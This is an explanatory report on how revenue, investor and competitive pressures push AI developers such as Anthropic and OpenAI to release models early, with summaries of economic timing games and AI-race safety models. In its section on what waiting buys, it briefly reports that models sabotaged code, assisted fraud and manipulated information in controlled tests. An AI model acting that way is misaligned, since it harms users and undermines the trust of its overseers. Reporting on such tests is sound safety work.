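# Revenue, fundraising and market-share pressures that push AI developers to release quickly

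## Why a developer would release a model soon, and why it might wait

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX (which runs xAI) and the Chinese company DeepSeek, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each time one of them finishes a model, it has to decide when to release it to customers or the public. Commercial considerations mostly favour an early release. Sales pay for computing, investors and job candidates notice visible progress, users tend to stay with a product they know, and a rival may be about to launch something similar. But a developer that waits can test the model for longer, improve it, and use it in-house in the meantime.

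Release timing matters for safety because testing takes time. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, warned that competitive pressure might lead developers to "deploy AI products more quickly and invest less in safety research". The evidence varies a good deal in quality on three separate questions: how strong that pressure is, which developers feel it most, and whether it will ease as AI systems do more of the research.

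### What a developer pays for, and when

A developer's largest expense is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power needed to train models and serve them to customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $18.8 billion of its $34.5 billion in operating expenses on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. The rest went on staff, marketing and fees to partners that resell Claude, among other things.

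Customers use only a minor part of that compute. The best breakdown comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers, Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The outlet estimated that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

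The training run that produces the finished model is a small part of a developer's research spending. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion that year running its models for users.

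So the developer has paid most of what a model costs before it sells any access to it. Vipra and Korinek describe a high fixed cost and a very low marginal cost: training costs the same for one customer as for a million, and each further customer adds little. On Tom's Hardware's figures, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. (Partner fees and marketing bring the 85 cents down to 66.)

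A delay is expensive because it postpones sales that are mostly margin, and because the model may sell well for only a short time. Epoch AI judged that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in open models in less than a year, and that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage if its capabilities stayed fixed. Money already spent is not in itself a reason to hurry, since it is spent whatever the release date.

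A developer pays to train its next model while the current one is still earning revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, illustrates this with a stylised example, which Dubach retells. A model that costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million is profitable on its own, but its successor costs roughly ten times as much. If that revenue and the successor's training cost fall in the same year, the company takes in $200 million and pays out $1 billion. If the company delayed the first model by six months, and sales were even through the year, it would lose half of that year's revenue and still owe the $1 billion.

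### Release and internal deployment

A finished model is useful to its developer before its release. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the company ever releases it. This is now a large part of what these models do. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

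Customer requests and research compete for the same chips. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Anthropic does not disclose how it divides that compute, and it reports that customer demand exceeds what it has.

A developer can also choose how widely to release a model. It can give access to a few chosen partners, open a limited preview, sell access to anyone, or publish the model itself for others to download, after which it cannot take the model back. The deployment lag is the time from when a model first exists inside the company to when the company releases it.

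### Five pressures towards an early release

Compute contracts make revenue urgent. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Daily Sabah reported that many of Anthropic's agreements require it to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. A model that sells well fills capacity the company must pay for anyway. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17 billion and spent $17.5 billion. The company blamed the resulting operating loss mainly on expensive short-term compute, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. But Anthropic ended that quarter with about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to CNN Chile, so another month of testing would hardly have left it unable to pay its suppliers. For a company in that position, a late release threatens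 the growth it is counting on when it signs its next compute contract.

Investors cover the costs that sales do not yet meet, and they have little to judge a developer by except what its models can do and how fast revenue follows. Press reports put Anthropic's value at listing between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The company's own estimate in May was $965 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). At these valuations, a strong model shortly before an offering could be worth far more than its first months of sales. The developer may not need a full release, because a benchmark score or a limited preview is also a capability demonstration, meaning public evidence of what a model can do.

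People who can train frontier models are scarce, and Vipra and Korinek count talent among the limited inputs that keep newcomers out of the market. Developers pay these people partly in shares, so a higher valuation makes a job offer worth more. Researchers may also prefer to work where the best-known models are made, which is plausible but harder to document because it doesn't appear in company accounts.

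Customers who sign up early can spend much more later. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% in September 2026, according to Financial Express, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. If switching to another supplier would lose those customers money, time or stored data (their switching cost), the company that reached them first keeps an extra profit, known as a first-mover advantage. But Anthropic warned investors that many of its largest clients have no long-term contract and could cut their spending or stop, The Korea Times reported. Vipra and Korinek rate first-mover advantages in this market as high, but add that these advantages require large, continuing investment in deployment, marketing and distribution.

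These pressures are stronger when a competitor is close behind. A developer that expects a rival to launch in June may launch in May, earlier than it would without competition. Economists call this preemption. A developer may also hurry to respond to a rival's launch, such as OpenAI's launch of its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. Competition also limits how much a developer will slow down on its own, even if it wants to. Amodei has called on the AI industry to slow the release of new capabilities, but the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's prospectus as a statement that the company will not slow down unless the others do.

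### What waiting buys

Waiting gives a developer time to find dangerous behaviour before its customers do. The Korea Times reported that Anthropic's researchers have seen models sabotage code, assist fraud and manipulate information in controlled tests. A company that finds such behaviour early can retrain or restrict the model before customers rely on it.

A few more months of work can also produce a better or cheaper model. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and improved efficiency. Waiting may also help a developer avoid releasing a disappointing model, which can reduce sales even if it arrives on time. The commentator thezvi links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to users' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, though he mentions seasonal effects as a rival explanation.

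A developer that delays releasing a model can let its own staff use it before rivals' staff have access. A company short of chips may also give up less by waiting than it seems, since it can use the compute for research instead of serving customers.

### How OpenAI came to need outside money

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that meant to develop AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, Kahn (2019) contrasted that phrase with what the company had since become. Two of the founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, had first planned to raise $100 million, but Elon Musk urged them to announce a commitment of $1 billion. By OpenAI's account, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In early 2017, its leaders concluded that they would need billions of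 dollars a year, mostly for compute. OpenAI has a stake in how this history is told, but the gap between what it raised and what it needed is so wide that the exact figures hardly matter.

In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it had decided to scale up much faster than planned. It would therefore have to invest billions in cloud compute, supercomputers, and attracting and keeping talented people. The new company could offer capped returns to investors and start-up-style shares to staff. The cap for the first investors was 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control of the company. Only board members without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might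 conflict.

OpenAI wrote that it could build the most value by developing new technologies, "not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to earn a return only once it had created safe artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do). It also repeated a promise to merge with a like-minded organisation, even if its investors then received no payouts, if that would avoid a race in which safety came second. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI four months later.

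OpenAI released its first product on 11 June 2020, fifteen months after the restructuring. Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, described it as technology for building apps that understand human language. The product was access to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets outside programmers send text to a model and receive text back. OpenAI (2020) said that the API would help cover costs and that commercial products were one of the ways "to make sure we have enough funding to succeed". Another reason it gave was that it could learn only from real use what goes wrong when people deploy such systems.

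That is an argument for releasing early to a few people, and OpenAI did roughly that. It started with a free two-month private beta, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). It reviewed each customer's app before it could go live, and offered the model only through an API so that it could cut off abusers. By September OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of applications for access. OpenAI continued to need money, writing in a later post on why its structure had to change again, "We once again need to raise more capital than we’d imagined."

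OpenAI ran short of donations, then took on investors, then released a product. This order suggests that the need for capital led OpenAI to start selling. It does not show that investors rushed the release of GPT-3, which may simply have been the first OpenAI model good enough to sell.

### Telling pressure from ability

Nearly all evidence about release dates is ambiguous, because a company that launches often may be under pressure or may be good at research. If Claude really does write over 90% of Anthropic's code, and if that speeds up the work as a whole, which involves more than writing code, then Anthropic would release models faster than before even without competitors.

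When a developer releases a model slowly or to few customers, an outsider may mistake a shortage of chips for caution. Anthropic says that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". If it gives a new model to only a few customers, an outsider would need to know how much spare computing capacity it had before attributing the decision to safety concerns.

The timing of a release doesn't establish the motive for it. The Korea Times wrote that Anthropic rolled out Opus 5.5 to counter OpenAI's momentum after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, and ahead of its own IPO. The timing fits, but it would have been the same if the model had just passed its last tests that week. Similarly, a release after a poor quarter doesn't show that the poor quarter caused it. According to thezvi, weaker models came first and slower sales followed. If so, Anthropic's researchers would have been working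 on a better model anyway.

Measuring development time and deployment lag separately helps somewhat in identifying rushed releases. The time from one finished model to the next mostly reflects the speed of research, while a decision to hurry should shorten the deployment lag, the time between finishing a model and releasing it. But a company under pressure may also cut training short, and AI tools may speed up testing as well as research. A release date that moves after an event unrelated to the model's readiness, such as a rival's announcement, is stronger evidence of pressure. A record of staff who asked for more time and did not get it is stronger still.

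## Economic models of when rivals launch a product

Economists have modelled this kind of timing decision since the early 1980s. Most of their papers describe a firm that can adopt a new production method now or later, but the same reasoning applies to a developer deciding when to release a finished model. Firms sometimes wait a surprisingly long time. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of this research, gives the example of the basic oxygen furnace, a breakthrough in steelmaking from 1949 that the first major American producer adopted only in 1964. The firms in these models consider only their own profits when choosing a date, not harm to anyone else.

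### One firm choosing alone

A firm without rivals weighs the benefit of improving its product against the sales it loses by waiting. Suppose a launch in week t is worth 60 + 8t − 0.4t² million dollars. Launching at once is worth $60 million. Each week of work improves the product, though by less than the week before, and also postpones sales. The two effects balance in week 10, when the value of a launch peaks at $100 million. By week 15 it has fallen to $90 million.

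Real firms have to guess at these numbers. In Jensen's 1982 model, a firm doesn't know whether a new technology will be profitable. Each period it receives a favourable or unfavourable signal and updates its estimate, and it adopts the technology once the estimate passes a threshold. Hoppe also describes Jensen's later result that a firm better at gathering and evaluating information should set a higher threshold and so tends to act later. If this carries over to AI, a developer with better tests may wait longer before a release, because it learns more from each extra week.

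The prospect of a better technology also gives firms a reason to wait. Balcer and Lippman showed in 1984 that news of a coming discovery can lead a firm to put off adopting the current technology. *Blocking entry in a timing game* models a firm choosing between technologies that arrive at different times, so the firm can have more than one good moment to enter. A developer whose next model is nearly ready has a similar choice between releasing the current one now and skipping it.

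### How a rival brings the launch forward

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models two firms that can each see when the other adopts a new technology and respond. For every date, it compares the payoff to a firm that adopts first on that date with the payoff to a firm whose rival adopts first then, and which picks its own best time to follow.

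Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, explains where these payoffs come from. Both firms earn their old profits until one of them acts. The first firm to act then earns more while it is alone, and the other earns the same as before or less. Once both have acted, they earn equal profits. The cost of acting falls over time, which gives the second firm a reason to wait before acting. The model also assumes that the first firm gains more by acting than the second does.

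In the illustrative example, suppose that launching second is worth $70 million. If Company A plans to launch in week 10 and earn $100 million, Company B would rather launch just before A and earn nearly $100 million than launch second. A can foresee this, so it picks a date just before B's, and B can foresee that too. The same reasoning pushes the launch earlier until about week 1.3, when launching first is also worth exactly $70 million. One company launches then, almost nine weeks earlier than it would have without a rival, and the $30 million advantage of launching first has disappeared. Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalization.

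A company that waited past week 1.3 would have a more valuable launch if it could still go first, but it doesn't wait because its rival would almost certainly launch in the meantime. If the two companies are identical, each has an even chance of being first. They avoid launching at the same moment because that is the worst outcome for both.

This result depends on what a firm does after a rival beats it to launch. In Reinganum's 1981 model, both firms fix their launch dates in advance, and the first to launch keeps its higher profit. A firm would gain little by launching a day before its rival, since the rival would still launch on its planned date. In the 1985 model, the beaten firm delays its launch until a better time, so a firm that launches a day before its rival might have the market to itself for months.

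The date of the first launch also depends on how much launching second is worth. If it is worth $95 million instead of $70 million, the first launch comes at about week 6.5. If it is worth $110 million, each company prefers to launch second, because even the best-timed first launch earns only $100 million. One possible outcome is then that A launches in week 10 and B follows. But if neither company is willing to go first, both may wait past week 10, losing sales each week in the hope that the other launches first. If both follow the same waiting strategy, there is a 50% chance that neither has launched by about week 13.

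(The example simplifies by giving second place a constant value. In Steg's version of the model, the value of second place can rise the later the first launch comes, because until then both firms go on earning their old profits.)

Two firms can also both delay without a contract. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from preemption is small enough, a late launch by both firms is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its plan while the other keeps to its own. In the earlier case where second place is worth $70 million, suppose launching together in week 20 would earn each company $105 million. A company that launched before the other would earn at most $100 million, so each will wait as long as it trusts the other to wait. The rush to week 1.3 is also an equilibrium, and the companies may end up there if they lose that trust.

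### Copying a rival, or beating it with a better product

A firm loses less by coming second if it can copy the winner's innovation. Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, modelled two firms competing to develop an innovation that the loser might later license or imitate. They found that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult. A leader that can easily copy a major innovation has less reason to develop it first.

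Their paper is about who develops something, so it applies only indirectly to a developer that already has a finished model. But easy copying should also weaken the case for hurrying a release, since a company that can soon match its rival loses less by being second. A new chatbot feature is probably easy to copy once customers have seen it. A capability that took months of training takes longer to match, though Epoch AI estimates that it still takes less than a year.

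The second firm may also do well because it has had longer to improve its product. In a 1995 model by Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, a product's quality rises until launch and then stays fixed. The first firm sells alone until the second launches a better product, after which the two compete on price. Hoppe reports that if improvement costs nothing, the firms always race to launch first, because the period alone on the market is worth more than having the better product.

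*Second-Mover Advantages in Dynamic Quality Competition* (Hoppe-Wewetzer and Lehmann-Grube, 2001) found that high research and development costs turn the race to launch into a waiting game, and that the advantage of going second grows as those costs rise. A later paper by the same economists, *Innovation timing games* (Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube, 2005), confirmed the result for new products with a more general method. For new production processes, it found that firms play a waiting game at any level of research costs.

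High research costs favour the second firm, even though it pays them for longer, probably because these costs make it launch sooner after the first. The first firm then has less time alone on the market before a better product arrives.

In this model, expensive research leads firms to delay launching. AI research is extremely expensive, but an AI developer keeps paying for it after a launch because it goes straight on to its next product, whereas a firm in the model stops paying once it launches. Delaying a finished AI system by a month therefore adds little to the developer's research bill, and the decision looks more like the costless case, in which firms race.

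### Laggards who give up

The launch models start with two firms that already have a product to launch. Economists have also studied the earlier stage using models of patent races, in which firms spend money to make a discovery and only the first to succeed wins the prize.

In some of these models, a tiny head start is enough to win. If progress is predictable and each firm can see where the other stands, the leader can match anything the laggard spends and still finish first, so the laggard quits. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), showed that this outcome depends on whether the laggard can leapfrog the leader. A laggard that can do so has a reason to stay in the race.

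A leader that has driven out its rivals has no need to hurry. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it were the only player. Competition changes the winner's behaviour only in the first stage of the race, if at all.

The race lasts longer when luck affects how fast research progresses. Harris and Vickers (1987) added this uncertainty in *Racing with Uncertainty*. In their main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap between them narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, also found that the leader works harder and that both firms speed up when the follower catches up.

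The table shows what each kind of model implies for three companies. Each model has two firms, so the last column extends its logic to a third.

| Kind of model | Leader | Close second | Distant third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Launches earlier than it would alone | Launches first if the leader hesitates, and otherwise follows later | Cannot launch first, so it changes nobody's date |
| Imitation | Makes small improvements, and big ones only if they are hard to copy | Loses little by being beaten if it can copy | Can catch up cheaply by copying |
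| Products that improve while held back | Launches early if research is cheap, waits if it is expensive | Arrives later with a better product | Needs a still better product to find customers |
| Patent race with uncertainty | Works hardest, especially when a rival is near | Keeps going, with less effort than the leader | Cuts its effort and may quit |

A firm in a distant third place therefore puts little pressure on the leader unless it can copy or leapfrog the leader. It may still have other reasons to launch quickly, such as needing cash, but these models leave out how firms pay for their research.

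### What firms have done in other industries

Few studies have tested these models on real launch dates. Hoppe cites one by Genesove on American daily newspapers' switch to offset printing presses between 1964 and 1967. In towns where one of two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new press, which suggests that a rival speeds up adoption. Hoppe counts this as evidence of preemption, but a newspaper might also buy a better press because it is losing readers to a competitor.

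*The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI* estimates the effects of these two motives separately, using data on when American hospitals bought MRI scanners. Competition changed the dates substantially, mostly because hospitals take business from one another and much less because they were trying to get in first. The same distinction matters for AI. A developer that brings a release forward because customers are leaving for a rival's product is responding to competitive pressure without trying to preempt anyone.

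Other studies give less support to the idea of a race. Karshenas and Stoneman studied when British firms adopted computer-controlled machine tools. They found that a firm's size and its expectations about prices affected the timing, but found little evidence that the number of earlier adopters or the order of adoption did. Golder and Tellis studied 50 markets and found that late movers did better on average and that almost half of the pioneers failed. Earlier research had made pioneers look more successful, partly because it left out the ones that failed.

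### How well the assumptions fit AI

In the basic preemption model, each firm acts once, but AI developers release several models a year. A developer that comes second in May can come first in August, which should make second place less of a disadvantage and the rush less severe. Models of repeated launches give mixed results. Riordan and Salant (1994) found that when two firms compete on price, the same firm makes every advance, and competition drives its total profit to zero. That need not happen if the firms compete in other ways, such as by choosing how much to produce. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* found that in a growing market, firms still earn profits under a broad range of realistic conditions. If demand is volatile enough, both firms wait until the date that is best for society. Anthropic's release of Opus 5.5 soon after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looks more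 like two companies taking turns than like one company making every advance.

AI has more than two developers, and Fudenberg and Tirole showed that the leader's extra profit doesn't always vanish when there are more than two firms. With more firms, it is more likely that one is ready to launch at any given time, which adds to the pressure to release quickly. But more rivals may also shorten the first firm's time alone on the market, which would reduce the gain from launching first. It is hard to say in general which effect is larger.

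The firms in the basic model know each other's position exactly, but AI developers can't see their rivals' progress until a launch or a leak. According to Hoppe, Hendricks showed in 1992 that doubt about a rival's ability to innovate delays the first launch and lets the leader keep part of its extra profit. In the numerical example, A might risk waiting until week 4 if it thought B probably had nothing to launch.

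Hidden progress may delay releases while speeding up the research behind them. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a firm that is behind may stay in a race it would otherwise abandon if it learns of its rival's progress only after a delay. In a model that includes a risk of disaster, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that a longer lag between building a capability and deploying it makes racing more tempting, because a firm can gain a larger lead before its rival can respond.

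Companies have more reason to launch early if they can update a product afterwards. In the model of Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, a product never improves once it is on sale, so a firm that wants a better product has to wait. But an AI developer can retrain a model, cut its price or add features after release. Suppose updates let the company in the numerical example recover half of what it loses by launching before week 10. An immediate launch would then be worth $80 million instead of $60 million. Second place is worth only $70 million, so each company would try to launch on the first day it could. Updates help less with mistakes that a company can't undo, such as publishing a dangerous model for anyone to download.

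The basic preemption model may fit AI worst in its assumption that the beaten firm puts off its launch because the cost of launching will fall. A developer with a nearly finished AI model has little reason to wait, since its chips are already paid for and its model loses value as newer ones appear. If it releases its model a week after its rival, the rival has had only one week alone on the market. That is close to Reinganum's case, in which a firm gains very little by jumping ahead. A company might still want to be first for the publicity, but it would have little reason to give up months of testing for a week's lead. When two developers' models are almost ready, preemption is therefore more likely to move a release by days or weeks than by months.

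## Models in which speed costs safety

In the launch models, a company that hurries risks only its own profit. AI risk researchers use models in which hurrying also makes a disaster more likely. Most of these describe how fast companies develop AI, and few describe when a company releases a finished AI system.

### Cutting precautions to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Later papers on AI races often cite this model. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

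A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. For a company, enmity can mean how much it would lose if a rival took the market.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the chance that its AI causes a disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

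When μ = 2 and enmity (e) is 1, two teams choose complete safety, but five teams choose a safety level (s) of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the safety of an AI it will probably never finish. Lowering enmity to 0.5 cuts the risk with five teams from 60% to 20%.

If every team can see every other team's capability, a runner-up that trails the leader by Δ can win only by choosing a safety level at least Δ below the leader's level, s. Winning would give it a payoff of at most s − Δ, while losing would give it (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore has no reason to try to win as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader chooses exactly that level. If e = 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

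The table shows the average chance of disaster in the same example, with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because some teams learn from it that they need to gamble. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to have any chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts them to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh say that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study a related question, how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety.

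Adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

Sharing the prize has the same effect as lowering enmity. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add to the model a promise by the winner to donate part of its profits to good causes. Suppose the winner donates half its profits, and companies regard the donation as 40% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then falls to 0.625, and a leader that is 0.3 ahead can raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.48.

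The model describes a race to build an AI, but it can also describe a developer deciding how long to test a finished one. Capability would then stand for how early the AI is ready, and safety for the time the developer spends testing it. The prize fits less well, because a developer that launches a week after its rival can still sell its AI. Enmity is therefore probably well below 1 in most launches, which gives developers less reason to skip tests. Enmity would be higher if the developers believed that whoever led at some point would stay ahead permanently.

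### Copying companies that cut corners

Han and colleagues (2020) modelled companies that copy whatever has worked for others. In the preprint, *To regulate or not* (2019), a company has to complete a number of development rounds to win a prize. It can take precautions, or skip them and move faster at the risk of a disaster. In the basic model, a disaster hurts only the company that caused it. A careful company usually loses the prize to one that skips precautions.

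*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) restates the model's payoffs, which can be used to work out when companies will skip safety precautions. Suppose that skipping them makes a company 1.5 times as fast and that the prize is large. Companies then end up skipping precautions if the risk of disaster is below about 78%. When the risk is between 33% and about 78%, they do so even though they would earn more in total if they were all careful. Below 33%, they earn more in total by skipping precautions, though this calculation leaves out harm to anyone else.

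In a version of the model described in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), companies have a commercial reason to be careful. A company's recklessness may become public, in which case nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which raises the risk of disaster if someone reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI). Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off, presumably because they expect a rival to get there otherwise. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether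 the market is above or below the critical size.

Tan's *The Suicide Region* adds the risk of catastrophe to a preemption model like those economists use to study launches. Standard investment theory predicts that people wait to invest or deploy when uncertainty is high. Tan tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up instead, although both acknowledge that AGI could fail catastrophically.

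### When two companies can both hold back

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions only once, whereas real developers can watch each other and react, so one company's restraint might encourage another's. In September 2026, after Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Fudenberg and Koh published a model of when this could happen between two companies that care only about profit.

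At each moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, below 1. The threshold represents things like the state of alignment research and how well institutions have prepared. There is no risk while both companies are at or below it. Once either company is above it, a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits could happen at any time.

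In this model, a company with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at a rate of exp(αA − βB). The number α measures how much a company's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers it. The model assumes that α is larger than β, so both companies earn more if they advance together.

With g = 0.5, α = 1, β = 0.6 and time measured in years, each company's profit grows by about 49% a year if both race, until a disaster happens. If both pace, meaning they advance at speed g so that they stay exactly at the threshold, each company's profit grows by about 22% a year with no risk of disaster.

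In the simplest case, the hazard (the yearly rate at which disaster strikes) is the same number, λ, anywhere above the threshold. Suppose that both companies start at the threshold and discount future profits at a rate r. As a multiple of current yearly profit, the two plans are worth:

- racing forever: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))
- pacing forever: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the hazard λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and it can be an equilibrium only then. In the example this threshold is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or about an 18% chance of disaster in a year. If the hazard is lower, a company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Threatening to race in response doesn't help, because both companies would rather race.

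There is also an upper limit, (1 − g)α, above which racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. In the example, it is 0.5, or about a 39% chance of disaster in a year. Above this limit, a leader would gain by pacing for a while even if its rival never slowed down, because the risk it avoided would outweigh the growth it gave up.

Between the two limits, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both companies would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve that alone. A company that slows down by itself gives up growth at the full rate α, while companies that slow down together each lose only α − β, because each also gains from its rival's slower progress.

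Companies that mostly take customers from each other may find it easier to hold back together. If β is 0.9 instead of 0.6, pacing can be an equilibrium from a hazard of 0.05, about a 5% chance of disaster in a year, because racing together would gain the companies little. But racing also remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 0.5, so they could still end up racing. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds. With g = 0.8 and β = 0.6, pacing can be an equilibrium from a hazard of 0.08, and racing stops being one above 0.2.

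Pacing also requires the leader to let its rival catch up. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the leader holds back while the company behind races. The leader won't hold back if capabilities are already far above the threshold, because it would give up too much growth waiting for safety to catch up, and the risk would continue in the meantime.

The numbers in the example are only illustrative, but under the original assumptions, a company that put the yearly chance of disaster at 10% would still race. The risk may have to be even higher before profit alone justifies restraint. The model counts only the companies' lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about harm to everyone else.

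### Why a longer deployment lag makes restraint harder

In another version of the model, new capabilities reach the market after a fixed lag. Until then they earn nothing, add no risk and stay hidden from the rival. A company that has been pacing can therefore start racing in secret. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the company has a lead of (1 − g) times the lag, which the rival can't close because both are now moving at full speed.

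With r = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.3 (about a 26% chance of disaster in a year), pacing can last only if the lag is about 1.2 years or less. With a hazard of 0.22, just above the lower limit, the longest lag that works is less than three months. If the hazard is above the upper limit, pacing is an equilibrium however long the lag is.

If a developer keeps a model private for six months to test it, its rivals can't tell whether it is being careful or pulling ahead, and they may speed up in case it's the latter. The developer doesn't have to release the model to reassure them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that it could let outside evaluators track its internal progress and make that progress public.

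The lag is fixed, so the model doesn't show how long a developer would choose to hold back an AI system. It also treats unreleased systems as harmless, although a developer's own use of one could cause a disaster too.

Fudenberg and Koh find that openness about capabilities makes restraint easier, while Armstrong and colleagues found that it raises the risk. The results differ because companies in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies compete repeatedly and each can respond if the other speeds up, which gives both a reason not to. This seems closer to the situation of AI developers, who release several models a year. But if the companies believed that a single breakthrough would settle the race, Armstrong and colleagues' result might be the better guide.

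### What a delay costs when defenders get a model first

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the release decision of a developer whose new AI model is good at finding software flaws. The AI model helps both defenders, who fix the flaws, and attackers, who exploit them. The developer can release it to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give defenders access some weeks before attackers. The developer's payoff is the defenders' welfare minus a fixed amount for each week that it keeps the AI model from the public.

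Defenders have more to do than attackers. They have to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write code that exploits it, or work backwards from a patch defenders have already shipped. A better AI model speeds up most of this work for both sides, but users install patches no faster than before, and attackers are still ready first. When both sides' AI improves from the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o to that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the modelled attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, and defenders end up hardly better off.

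Early access gives defenders time to ship patches while attackers still have the previous model. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the developer's best choice is to give defenders a 24-week head start. Compared with an immediate public release, this improves defenders' welfare by 3.48 units, where one unit is the damage from a one-week attack on an unpatched flaw. The developer loses 1.2 units from the delay.

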